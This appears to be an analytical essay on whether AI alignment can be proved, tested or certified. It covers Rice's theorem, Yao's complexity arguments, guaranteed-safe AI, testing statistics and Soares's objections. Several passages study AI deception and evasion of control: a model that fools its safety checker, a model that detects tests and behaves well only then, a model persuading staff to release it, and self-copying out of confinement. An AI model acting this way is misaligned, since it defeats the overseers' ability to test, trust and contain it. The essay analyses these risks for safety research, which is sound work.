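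Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate knows that the problem is finished, but a planner working on street crime never knows this, because there is always something more to try. Planners stop for reasons outside the problem itself, either because they run out of time, money or patience or because they decide that the result is good enough.

Solutions to wicked problems are also better or worse, rather than true or false. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can verify a checkmate, but no expert can settle from the facts alone whether a motorway route's benefit to commuters matters more than the neighbourhood it may ruin. If alignment is like this, it makes little sense to ask whether someone has found *the* solution. People can only ask whether one arrangement is better than another, and whether they are willing to live with it.

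The essay credits Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with identifying AI safety as a wicked problem. The words it quotes come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which applies the idea more selectively. The paper says that managing AI risk "contains multiple wicked problems" and is not primarily a technical challenge, but it pairs each group of wicked problems with a tame one. Under loss of control, the tame problem is to find methods that make current AIs follow instructions. The wicked problems include steering a population of AIs through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build ever more capable successors. The paper calls this wicked because nobody can completely define the requirements, each attempted solution changes the problem, and there is no clear way to test safeguards fully in advance.

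So their argument is mostly about handing research over to AI, which is also central to Leike's plan, and much less about whether people can align a particular model. They also don't rule out superintelligence, and think a slow recursion under international supervision, with little tolerance for risk, could eventually produce it.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of its ten problems are not wicked, because people could test the solutions. It allows that problems directly involving human values are better candidates for the label, since they lack stopping rules and nobody can test the proposed answers. On this account, whether alignment is wicked depends on how someone states the problem. Making AI serve everyone's values has no stopping rule, while making sure a particular model does not copy itself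 out of the company's computers has a fairly clear condition for success, even if it is hard to tell in advance whether the model will meet it.

### How much of alignment the premises cover

The "aligned to whom?" problem may also be less severe than the essay suggests, since societies have banned murder and enforced contracts without first settling moral philosophy. One reader replied that most societies already have a fairly consistent answer, which is that capable adults can make their own decisions unless they would significantly harm other people. By that rule, people may use AI to help themselves but not to hurt others, which roughly matches AI companies' usage policies. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar proposal based on law, which would require AI systems to take reasonable care not to cause harm, to tell no outright lies, and to be loyal to the people they work for.

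These rules leave plenty to argue about, including what counts as harm, but the worst fears about AI depend much less on such arguments. Users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things from AI, but almost none of them want it to seize power from all of them. The target for preventing loss of control is therefore much more stable than the target for making AI fair, tactful or politically neutral. The first target might shift if people came to welcome AI rule, as Großmann's idea of performative target shift allows, but such a change wouldn't require a new vote every year.

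This reply does not refute the premise that AI systems change. A method that stops today's models from seeking power may fail on a model that is much better at noticing opportunities to gain it, so someone has to check the method again.

*Non-termination*, an essay that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with AI, takes the upkeep view further. It claims that systems never come to an end on their own, so any safeguard built as a permanent fix will decay. It predicts that oversight will become a matter of procedure, approval will become a ritual, and people will increasingly see decisions in the terms that AI offers them. The essay usefully says what would count against it: durable safeguards that maintain themselves without continual adaptation. But several of its predictions, including that methods will keep needing revision and that the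 problem won't feel finished, also follow from the ordinary view that alignment is solvable but not yet solved.

The essay's example of mathematics also counts against its argument. Mathematicians do revise the foundations of their field, which is why the essay says it never concludes, but they also prove theorems, and hardly any correctly proved theorem has ever needed upkeep. A field of research can go on forever while the people in it permanently settle individual questions.

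### Smallpox, aircraft and ciphers

Comparisons with parenting, marriage, diplomacy and economics all support the view that alignment needs ongoing upkeep, so it also helps to compare alignment with work that ended or that people regularly sign off.

The campaign against smallpox ended. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign had a clear standard for success, which was that nobody was catching smallpox from anyone else. It also had a standard for evidence. Teams had to keep searching a region for at least two years after its last known case before the World Health Organization accepted that the disease was gone. Public health involves many conflicting values, but they didn't keep this problem from ending.

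Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. It had no animal host, it caused a visible rash, one vaccine worked against it everywhere, and nobody was competing to release improved versions of it. Even so, some upkeep remains, because the United States and Russia still guard stocks of the virus. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching it from a laboratory. Eradication also ended the problem by removing the virus, so it is more like permanently banning superintelligence than making it safe.

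Aviation safety is a task without an end, but passengers still fly in aircraft that regulators have certified. Each certification covers a particular design, within stated limits on how airlines may operate it. Regulators require repairs when new faults appear, and new approval when a manufacturer changes the design significantly. American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashes killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded it in March 2019. It returned to service after Boeing changed its software and pilots received new training. The original approval was a serious mistake, but it doesn't follow that certifying an aircraft is never justified.

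Cryptography may be the closest comparison, because its practitioners expect intelligent opponents who keep improving. The United States adopted a cipher called DES as a federal standard in 1977. By 1998 computers were fast enough that a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in less than three days. The government approved a replacement, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005. Nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable. Governments and banks rely on it because experts attacked it publicly for years without finding a practical way to break it. They expect to replace it if somebody finds one. DES was useful for about two decades, and approving it did not require anyone to believe that cryptography was finished.

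### Clearing one system at a time

Even if work on alignment never ends, people can still approve particular systems for particular uses. An approval might specify one version of a model, the tasks it may do, the tools it may use and the monitoring it needs, and expire when the developer retrains the model. Whoever issued it would need good evidence about that model in those conditions, but not about what people will value in a hundred years.

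Großmann's position is compatible with this. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but objects to relying *only* on one-time certification. He reads MIRI's demand for a halt "until" alignment is solved as requiring a solution that works once and for all. Yudkowsky's minimal bar, which concerns one system and one task, is closer to a clearance.

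But AI would be harder to clear than aircraft. An airliner has one main use, while people use the same general-purpose model to write software, give medical advice and run other AI agents. Großmann also argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. Clearing one model to advise a doctor would therefore be little evidence that ten thousand copies of it would be aligned when bargaining with each other.

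A clearance can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. DES failed in a similar way, because attackers got more powerful computers while the cipher stayed the same. Whoever clears an AI would have to keep checking for changes in the world as well as in the model.

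### Upkeep when a mistake is final

Critics of the upkeep view can reply that maintenance only works if people survive their mistakes. After a mistake, parents can apologise and central banks can cut interest rates, and Boeing was able to fix its aircraft. If a superintelligence escapes human control, there may be no second attempt. The essay acknowledges that its comparison with parenting is weak here. Its author struggles to keep ten-year-olds aligned despite being smarter and more powerful than they are, whereas AGI would have that advantage over humans.

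The theory of wicked problems supports this reply. Another property Rittel and Webber give wicked problems is that every attempt counts, because a city cannot build a motorway as an experiment and then put everything back as it was. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, describes such interventions as "irreversible one-shot operations". People who recommend patient trial and error on the grounds that alignment is wicked leave out this part of the theory.

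Those who see alignment as ongoing upkeep can answer that the possibility of irreversible mistakes changes when the work must happen but doesn't give it an end. People would have to check that a potentially dangerous system is safe before using it, increase AI's capabilities in steps small enough that they could recover from a mistake at each one, and be prepared to refuse the next step. People disagree about whether such small steps exist.

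Upkeep with stakes this high has some precedent. Governments have had to avoid nuclear war for about eighty years without ever solving the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give deterrence part of the credit, but they also cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a sign of how close the world came to disaster. The record is encouraging, but nobody knows how much of it was luck.

Even very careful upkeep fails eventually if the risk at each step stays the same. Suppose that every new generation of AI carries an independent 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* generations is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 50% after 69 generations and keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%. People who favour indefinite upkeep therefore need a reason to expect the risk to keep shrinking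 fast enough. One possible reason is Carlsmith's hope that safe superintelligences would be much better than humans at making their successors safe. Without such a reason, upkeep would have to include an eventual stop to building more powerful systems.

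## Whether alignment could be proved mathematically

A proof that a system is safe would be an excellent reason to expect the risk to shrink. It would also be the simplest answer to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that no proof, test or track record could justify believing that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Some sceptics reply that mathematicians have shown such proofs to be impossible. They usually rely on a theorem that the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

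### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem applies to questions about what a program does, such as whether it will ever delete a company's backups, but not to questions about what its code looks like, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

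The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which asks for a way to tell whether any given program will eventually finish, or "halt", instead of running forever. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. An algorithm that could detect misbehaviour in every program could also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

To see why, imagine that a company sells a perfect checker, which takes any program and correctly prints "safe" or "unsafe". A customer gives it a program with two instructions:

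1. Search through the even numbers from 4 upwards, and stop on finding one that is not the sum of two prime numbers.
2. Delete the backups.

Consider a program with two instructions. The first is to search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the second is to do something harmful. The search is only arithmetic, so the program does harm only if the search ends. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A checker that could tell whether any program is safe would settle the question, because "safe" would mean that the search never ends.

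The customer can then replace the search with any other program, isolated so that it cannot affect the backups itself. The checker would then show whether that program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way to defeat an alignment checker. An adversarial AI could contain a copy of the checker, run it on its own code, and do the opposite of what the checker predicted, misbehaving if it printed "aligned" and behaving perfectly if it printed "misaligned".

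Therefore, no procedure can decide for every possible AI whether it is aligned, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular AI is safe. For example, a program that prints the number 7 and stops clearly won't delete any backups. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes prints "don't know". The adversarial AI could not fool such a checker, but it would not be approved either. Programmers already accept a similar tradeoff when they use languages that reject some correct programs in order to exclude certain errors.

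A regulator could therefore refuse permission for any AI that the checker did not approve. To prove this approach unworkable, sceptics would have to show that the checker would print "don't know" for every AI powerful enough to be worth building, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to believe that it would.

People have also proved important facts about programs much more complicated than one that prints 7. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 contained about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly twenty person-years. The team had designed seL4 with the proof in mind, but nobody designs the billions of weights in a modern AI model.

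### Checks that would take too long

Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has limited memory, so with enough time someone could check it by working through every state its memory can be in. Melo and colleagues point out that this hardly helps in practice, since a computer with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states. Even a prompt of 100 characters, stored in 800 bits, can take about 10<sup>240</sup> forms, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Sceptics can therefore still argue that checking an AI is possible but would take far too long.

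In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao claims that verifying that an AI is safe is "coNP-complete". A problem is in the class coNP if a single counterexample, once found, quickly shows that the answer is no. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in the class. All known methods for solving such problems take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists.

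Yao's proof builds an AI from a logical formula with *m* variables, each of which can be true or false. The AI acts safely when the formula is true and dangerously when it is false, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations of values. Anyone who could quickly check the safety of every AI of this type could also quickly recognise every formula that is always true, and recognising such formulas is a coNP-complete problem.

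The argument assumes that the AI is flexible enough to compute any such formula, that "safe" means safe on every possible input, and that society will tolerate less and less risk as AI becomes more powerful. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable, misaligned AI would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want an AI to be safe on every input, but it doesn't justify the theorem's focus on the AI that is hardest to check, since developers are free to build one that is easier to check.

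Another difficulty is that Yao's proof works only if the tolerated share of dangerous inputs is smaller than 1 in 2<sup>*m*</sup>. Yao suggests a tolerance of one in a billion, which the proof covers only when *m* is 29 or less. There are then at most 537 million inputs, and a company could try them all. For more complex systems, the threshold drops below one in a billion and the proof no longer applies. This contradicts Yao's claim that the suggested tolerance falls "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The proof applies to complex systems only if people demand something very close to perfection.

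Yao also claims that the set of safe AIs has "measure zero". A dart thrown at a wall has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width, and Yao thinks that safe settings of a neural network's weights are equally rare. In the proof, Yao defines a network's safety margin as its distance from dangerous behaviour, and calls the network robustly safe if this margin is at least some amount ε. Yao then assumes that some small change in the weights will nearly always reduce the margin, and concludes that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one.

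This conclusion does not follow. If a network's margin is exactly ε, a tiny change can make it unsafe. But if the margin is twice ε, a tiny change leaves it well above the limit, because the margin varies continuously with the weights, as Yao notes in the proof. Such a network has safe neighbours in every direction, so the safe set has some width. Yao's simulation also supports this. Of 50,000 simple AI policies chosen at random, 0.372%, or about 186, fell below the chosen hazard threshold. Safe policies were rare in this sample but not infinitely rare, and developers do not choose weights at random anyway.

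Yao's claims have become stronger since the first version of the paper, which presented limits on computation and disclaimed any philosophical impossibility. The revised version opens with an "Enumeration Paradox". People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well in the real world. Yao argues that teaching an AI those rules would require examples covering every case, which people could produce only if they already had the list. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", but later in the same version describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

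Machine learning is useful because models can often handle cases missing from their training examples, and the paradox does not account for this. A model can learn to recognise cats without anyone listing every possible photograph of one. It will still make mistakes, so the paradox is a good reason not to expect perfection from training alone. But it does not show that the mistakes must be catastrophic, or that nobody can add safeguards that don't depend on training.

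### Systems designed for proof

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude from it that developers should build safety into the design from the start, instead of training arbitrary models and then trying to align them. Developers would begin with a small set of components proved safe and combine them only in ways proved to keep the result safe. They could build an unlimited number of different AIs this way, and the proof would cover every one.

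Proving a property for each part of a system and inferring it for the whole works well for some properties. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation, so a stack of fifty layers also finishes in a fixed time. It is harder to see how this would work for harmlessness, since two steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Großmann's objection that alignment "does not compose" applies here too.

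Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter, in which a "judge" program checks whether the AI's answer to a request is acceptable. If it is not, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. The system therefore never gives an answer that the judge would reject, however badly the underlying model behaves. This is also a counterexample to another of Yao's claimed theorems, that for any list of alignment techniques, some AI defeats them all. In the proof, Yao constructs an AI that behaves badly before anyone applies the techniques to it, but a filter can still replace everything that AI produces.

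The filter only works if the model finishes its answer, so Melo and colleagues want a guarantee that every AI system will halt. A single pass through a language model always halts. But an AI agent runs the model repeatedly, using each result to decide what to do next, and this loop might never end. A judge that approves each answer may also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward for continuing.

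The counter is safer than the penalty, because the penalty only works if the AI is trying to maximise the score that includes it, and that is part of what people want to prove. Neither would necessarily stop a second program that the AI had started on somebody else's computer, and the AI could do a lot of damage before it halts. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment *decidable*, meaning that a computer could in principle check it, but that this does not solve the alignment problem.

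The hardest part is writing the judge. If the AI's answer is itself a program, the judge has to predict what that program will do, and Rice's theorem applies again. The judge could avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof of safety. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is mechanical and usually quick, so people could leave the search to an AI they did not trust. They would still have to specify exactly what the proof must show.

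### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme for doing this. Their co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" AI in their sense needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
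- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. The specification might require that the drug's concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a certain level. The world model would contain equations for how quickly the body removes the drug, with a range of values to allow for differences between patients. The verifier would then prove that the pump never causes an overdose in any patient within that range.

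The main objection to proving alignment mathematically is that a proof covers a model of the world, and the world may differ from the model. Suppose a drug pump has been proved safe using equations for how quickly patients clear the drug. If a patient has an undiagnosed kidney disease and clears the drug more slowly than the equations allow, the pump gives an overdose even though the proof contains no mistake. Similarly, the 2009 proof that the seL4 operating system kernel was correct depended on the hardware working as described. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in widely used processors that could leak secrets even from programs whose code contained no errors.

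Dalrymple and colleagues include this limit in their definition, which covers safety only "with respect to the world model". They want the model to cover every relevant effect of the AI and to make cautious assumptions where people are uncertain. They also allow several models at once, so that a guarantee need not depend on a single model being right. But caution can make a system less useful. If the range for the painkiller includes severe kidney disease, the pump may be unable to give anyone enough to relieve their pain.

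A superintelligence would make this much harder. The world model would have to cover how people respond to an AI far more persuasive than they are, and what the AI could do with technologies not yet invented. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the weakness of testing with a self-driving car that might pass extensive tests, only for human drivers to become more aggressive around it once they got used to it. A world model that predicted drivers' behaviour from how they drove earlier would have the same weakness.

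The approach can still be useful. Engineers also base their calculations on a model of a bridge. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A proof also lets people examine a written set of assumptions about the world and argue over whether each one is true, instead of trying to understand billions of weights.

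Writing the specification is a different problem, because it has to state what counts as acceptable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed specification of human values can keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous and meets new situations. Its reason is that the known ways around each philosophical difficulty undermine one another once the specification can no longer be revised. According to the paper, a system with a fixed specification that stayed aligned under those conditions would refute this claim. Even if the claim is right, narrower specifications, such as one that forbids an AI to copy itself to another computer, don't require a theory of human values.

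In practice, the work has moved towards narrower problems like this. Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One part of it, Technical Area 2, was supposed to develop a general-purpose method for building AI with guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership described broadening its mathematical tools instead. The original target was controlling physical machinery, and the new ones include verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents.

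In 2026 ARIA said that its Safeguarded AI programme was shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It says the core mission, a mathematical toolkit for giving assurance about AI, has not changed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* reuses the name Technical Area 2 for these applications. Engineers can already write precise specifications for software and chips, and success there would do little to solve the problem of modelling a superintelligence's effects on the world. The shift does not show that a general method is impossible.

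### Arguments that control is impossible in principle

One of Yampolskiy's arguments that nobody can control a superintelligence uses a paradox. Someone could order an AI that is supposed to follow every order to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so no AI can follow every possible order. This is true, but no soldier or employee can follow every possible order either, and an AI that replied that the order made no sense would not be a threat.

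He also points out that nobody has proved that controlling a superintelligence is possible, and says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending years on it. That is a sensible reason to fund research into the limits of control, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that control is impossible, since people often build things without first proving that they can.

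Other sceptics argue that AI is inherently unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in "irreducible and unpredictable" ways. This unpredictability may not matter, as with the chess program whose moves a beginner cannot foresee. Nobody can currently predict whether the program that searches for an unusual even number will ever try to delete the backups, but we can predict that any attempt will fail if the only backups are on a disconnected disk. Proving that a superintelligence could not get round such a barrier would be far harder, but not because of Gödel's or Turing's results.

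A further argument comes from engineering. An AI that acts in the world has to observe the effects of its actions, compare them with its aims and correct its mistakes. It can observe only a tiny fraction of those effects, and small effects that it misses may grow into large ones. Adding components to monitor the effects creates more effects to monitor. Supporters of this argument then imagine an AI that mines its own materials and makes its own chips. They expect something like natural selection to favour components that happen to change the environment in ways that help hardware survive and multiply. Since hardware can tolerate conditions that would kill people, they conclude that even an AI that was aligned at first would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. One estimate is that this would happen in less than 500 years.

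No controller can track everything, but a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking a single molecule of air. Supporters acknowledge that the question is whether people can have as much control as they need. They have not shown that this is impossible. Critics reply that an aligned superintelligence would notice the drift and prevent it, for example by using error correction when it copied its code. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a machine built from unreliable parts can calculate reliably if it has enough redundancy and the parts do not fail too often.

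The supporters answer that engineers know exactly what counts as an error in a stored number, but that nobody can define drift away from human values as precisely. This difficulty is serious for complete alignment but less serious for the disaster they predict, because an AI could measure whether the air was still breathable. Selection also needs variation, and an AI that copied its components accurately and discarded the faulty ones would leave very little. The argument identifies a risk that people should study before building self-sustaining machines, but it doesn't prove that the risk is unavoidable.

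### What the theorems do to premise 2

None of these results establishes Premise 2, that no proof *can* justify belief in safety. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, and the sound part of Yao's argument makes it unlikely that anyone will find a checker that is fast on all of them. Neither rules out designing a powerful AI together with a proof of its safety. The weaker claim that nobody has such a proof today is clearly true, since nobody has even written a specification and a world model that would cover everything a frontier model can do.

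The weaker version would be enough to block an announcement in 2026 that alignment is solved, but only if such an announcement needed a proof. The strictest advocates do not ask for one, and Soares explicitly rejects the demand. The theorems therefore do little to support the accusation that people like him have set an impossible standard.

Proof is also less separate from the other routes to justified belief than premise 2 suggests. A guarantee about the painkiller pump is only as good as the medical evidence behind its equations. Similarly, a proof that the software confining an AI has no flaws could be an important part of a safety case, but it would not rule out the AI persuading an employee to release it. Assessing that risk would require evidence about how persuasive the AI is and how carefully employees follow the rules.

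## What tests, inspection and track records can show

Tests can refute a claim of safety much more easily than they can establish one. If a company says that its AI will never help anyone build a bomb, a single transcript of the AI doing so disproves the claim, but even a million harmless transcripts don't prove it, because the next one may be different.

Decades ago, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get every one right. The essay *Testing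 can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for cases where a tester can try every possible input. Nobody can do this with a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts.

Dijkstra's solution was for programmers to give each program a structure from which people could see that it was correct. Nobody structures the weights of a neural network in this way, so finding out what happens inside one is itself a research problem.

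Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a break-in shows that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in may still happen later. A break-in despite a safeguard refutes the claim that the safeguard is *sufficient*, but no observation can refute the claim that it is *necessary*, because that would take a system known to be secure without it. For example, Herley used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that a secure password has to be longer. He concludes that new information can add to the list of required safeguards but never shorten it.

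A regulator of AI could easily end up in this position, adding a test after every incident and never finding grounds to drop one. But Herley's argument applies to claims with no time limit. If someone claims that every system without a certain safeguard will fail within a year, a system that lasts a year without it refutes the claim. Evidence can support or refute claims about how often a system fails over a stated period, and statisticians have worked out how much evidence such claims need.

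### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose an AI has the same small chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is probably below one in 500. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one failure per billion hours, which Navaie cites, takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

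Testers can save time by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but the systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

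AI companies are much better off in this respect, because copying a model costs almost nothing. A chatbot that has a hundred million conversations a day will have three billion in a month. If none of them contains a particular kind of failure, the failure rate is probably below one in a billion conversations. Companies can therefore measure some kinds of misbehaviour very precisely, as long as somebody notices each failure. They need that precision, because at that scale a failure rate of one in a million would mean a hundred failures a day.

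*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a different method, which starts from what an observer already believes. If someone who knows nothing about a program's reliability watches it run for *s* hours without failure, then under the paper's assumptions the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *s*/(*s* + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must either watch a billion such hours first or have strong reasons for confidence from the start.

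Littlewood and Strigini also consider combining different kinds of evidence, which premise 2 of the sceptical argument has to rule out as a route to justified belief. A long clean test of a program is more reassuring if its makers have succeeded with similar programs before. But Littlewood and Strigini expect only a modest improvement, because the makers' record is usually short. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of its working next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company that had safely built ten generations of AI, the chance of the eleventh being safe would be 11/12, leaving a chance of about 8% that it goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think even such estimates are probably optimistic, since each new product differs from the previous ones. They conclude that engineers who achieved an extremely low failure rate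 would not know it until people had used the product for a very long time.

These limits matter less for a more modest standard, such as Yudkowsky's minimal bar, which allows a risk of just under 50%. If an AI has worked for two months without a catastrophe, the formula gives it a two-thirds chance of getting through a one-month pivotal task under the same conditions, which is enough for Yudkowsky's bar. But the conditions would be different, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to turn a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another. Two months of writing software would be little evidence of how an AI would behave when it had the power to stop every other AI project in the world.

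Engineers have found ways to work within these limits. The airliner certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote relies on good engineering practice and sets no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show that a program met one. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, so anyone who wants a lower risk has to add separate protection. A developer who followed the nuclear example would assume that a model's alignment might fail, and would add separate safeguards so that one failure did not cause a catastrophe. This is sensible as long as those safeguards can contain the model.

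### Defects that stay hidden during tests

The formulas above assume that an AI behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. To see how much depends on this, suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden defect, and that each test has a 1% chance of exposing the defect if it exists. A defective model would pass 500 tests in a row with probability 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.66%. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a model with 500 clean results is defective is

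(0.1 × 0.0066) / (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%.

Suppose instead that a defective model always behaves well when it is being tested. It would pass all 500 tests, just as a safe model would, so the clean results are no evidence either way. The chance of a defect is still 10%, and more tests would not change it.

Most realistic cases fall in between. Every row of the table starts from a 10% chance that the model has a defect. In the second row, a defective model recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in those. In the third row, there is a 5% chance of a defect that tests can expose as easily as in the first row, and a 5% chance of a defect that no test can expose.

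| How a defect shows up in tests | Chance of a defect after 500 clean tests | After 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each test has a 1% chance of exposing it | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| The model recognises nine tests out of ten | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Half of the possible defects never show up | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| The model recognises every test | 10% | 10% |

If a model recognises only some of the tests, testers can still learn what they want to know by running more of them (ten times as many in this example). Testing fails only for defects that never show up in any test. Testers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests, as well as how many it passes.

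Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not perfectly. Some wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

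These findings make a model's good behaviour in odd moral dilemmas weaker evidence about what it will do in ordinary use. They don't show that any model is hiding a plan. A model may simply have learned that such dilemmas call for caution, much as most people drive more carefully during a driving test.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by placing them within ordinary work or replaying tasks from real users. They can also keep monitoring the model after release. A model that can never be sure whether it is being tested may behave well in real situations too, in case they are tests. But some situations are very hard to stage. Testers can build a convincing fake bank, but they can't build a convincing fake opportunity to take over the world, and they shouldn't offer a real one. A model could therefore recognise the most important tests even if it missed almost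 all the ordinary ones.

### Three reasons to trust an AI

Soares asks developers to imagine that they are about to launch an AGI and believe, with at least 50% confidence, that it will carry out a pivotal task and that things will go well. He then asks what justifies that belief. He sorts the possible answers into three groups and thinks all of them will fail.

Developers might *check the AI's output* by having experts approve its plan before anyone acts on it. Soares objects that people cannot judge a plan powerful enough to do the job. In his example, the plan contains long strands of DNA that supposedly code for a protein factory, which would then build a molecular-scale factory. The reviewers could hardly confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else. In a real plan, the AI would also have to run experiments and choose its next steps based on the results, so anyone who approved the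 plan would be trusting future decisions they had not seen.

This objection is strong for pivotal tasks but weaker for many others. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, whoever wrote it. Alignment research, which Leike wants to hand to AI, is a mixed case. If an AI invents a tool for finding hidden goals, people can test it on models in which they have planted such goals. They would find it much harder to check the AI's argument that the tool will also work on a superintelligence.

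Alternatively, developers might *understand the AI's thinking*. They may not know what it will do, but they can see how it reaches its decisions and that it never considered killing people. This is Dijkstra's approach of looking inside. Soares is pessimistic because developers train these systems instead of designing them, and understand very little of what goes on inside. He also expects an AI to have reasons to seek power by default, whatever its goals. But he admits that his case against this approach is the weakest of the three, and notes that many researchers are working on it.

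Finally, developers might rely on *precedent*, arguing that they have run the AI on many similar tasks and trained away the problems. Soares replies that he knows of no pivotal task with safe versions to practise on. He argues that an AI clever enough to design molecular machines that could melt every GPU would probably realise when the stakes were real. Even a hostile AI would have good reason to behave until then.

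Some proposals use precedent to justify a claim about how an AI thinks. As Soares understood it, an early plan of Christiano's would have built an AI's thinking out of short, humanlike steps, each with a good track record. Soares doubts that the first AGIs will be built this way. He also asks what would stop harmless steps from adding up to a harmful plan. Anyone trying to prove a system safe part by part faces the same difficulty. Even a tool that scores highly at finding goals planted by researchers has a similar weakness, because goals that develop naturally in training may be harder to find.

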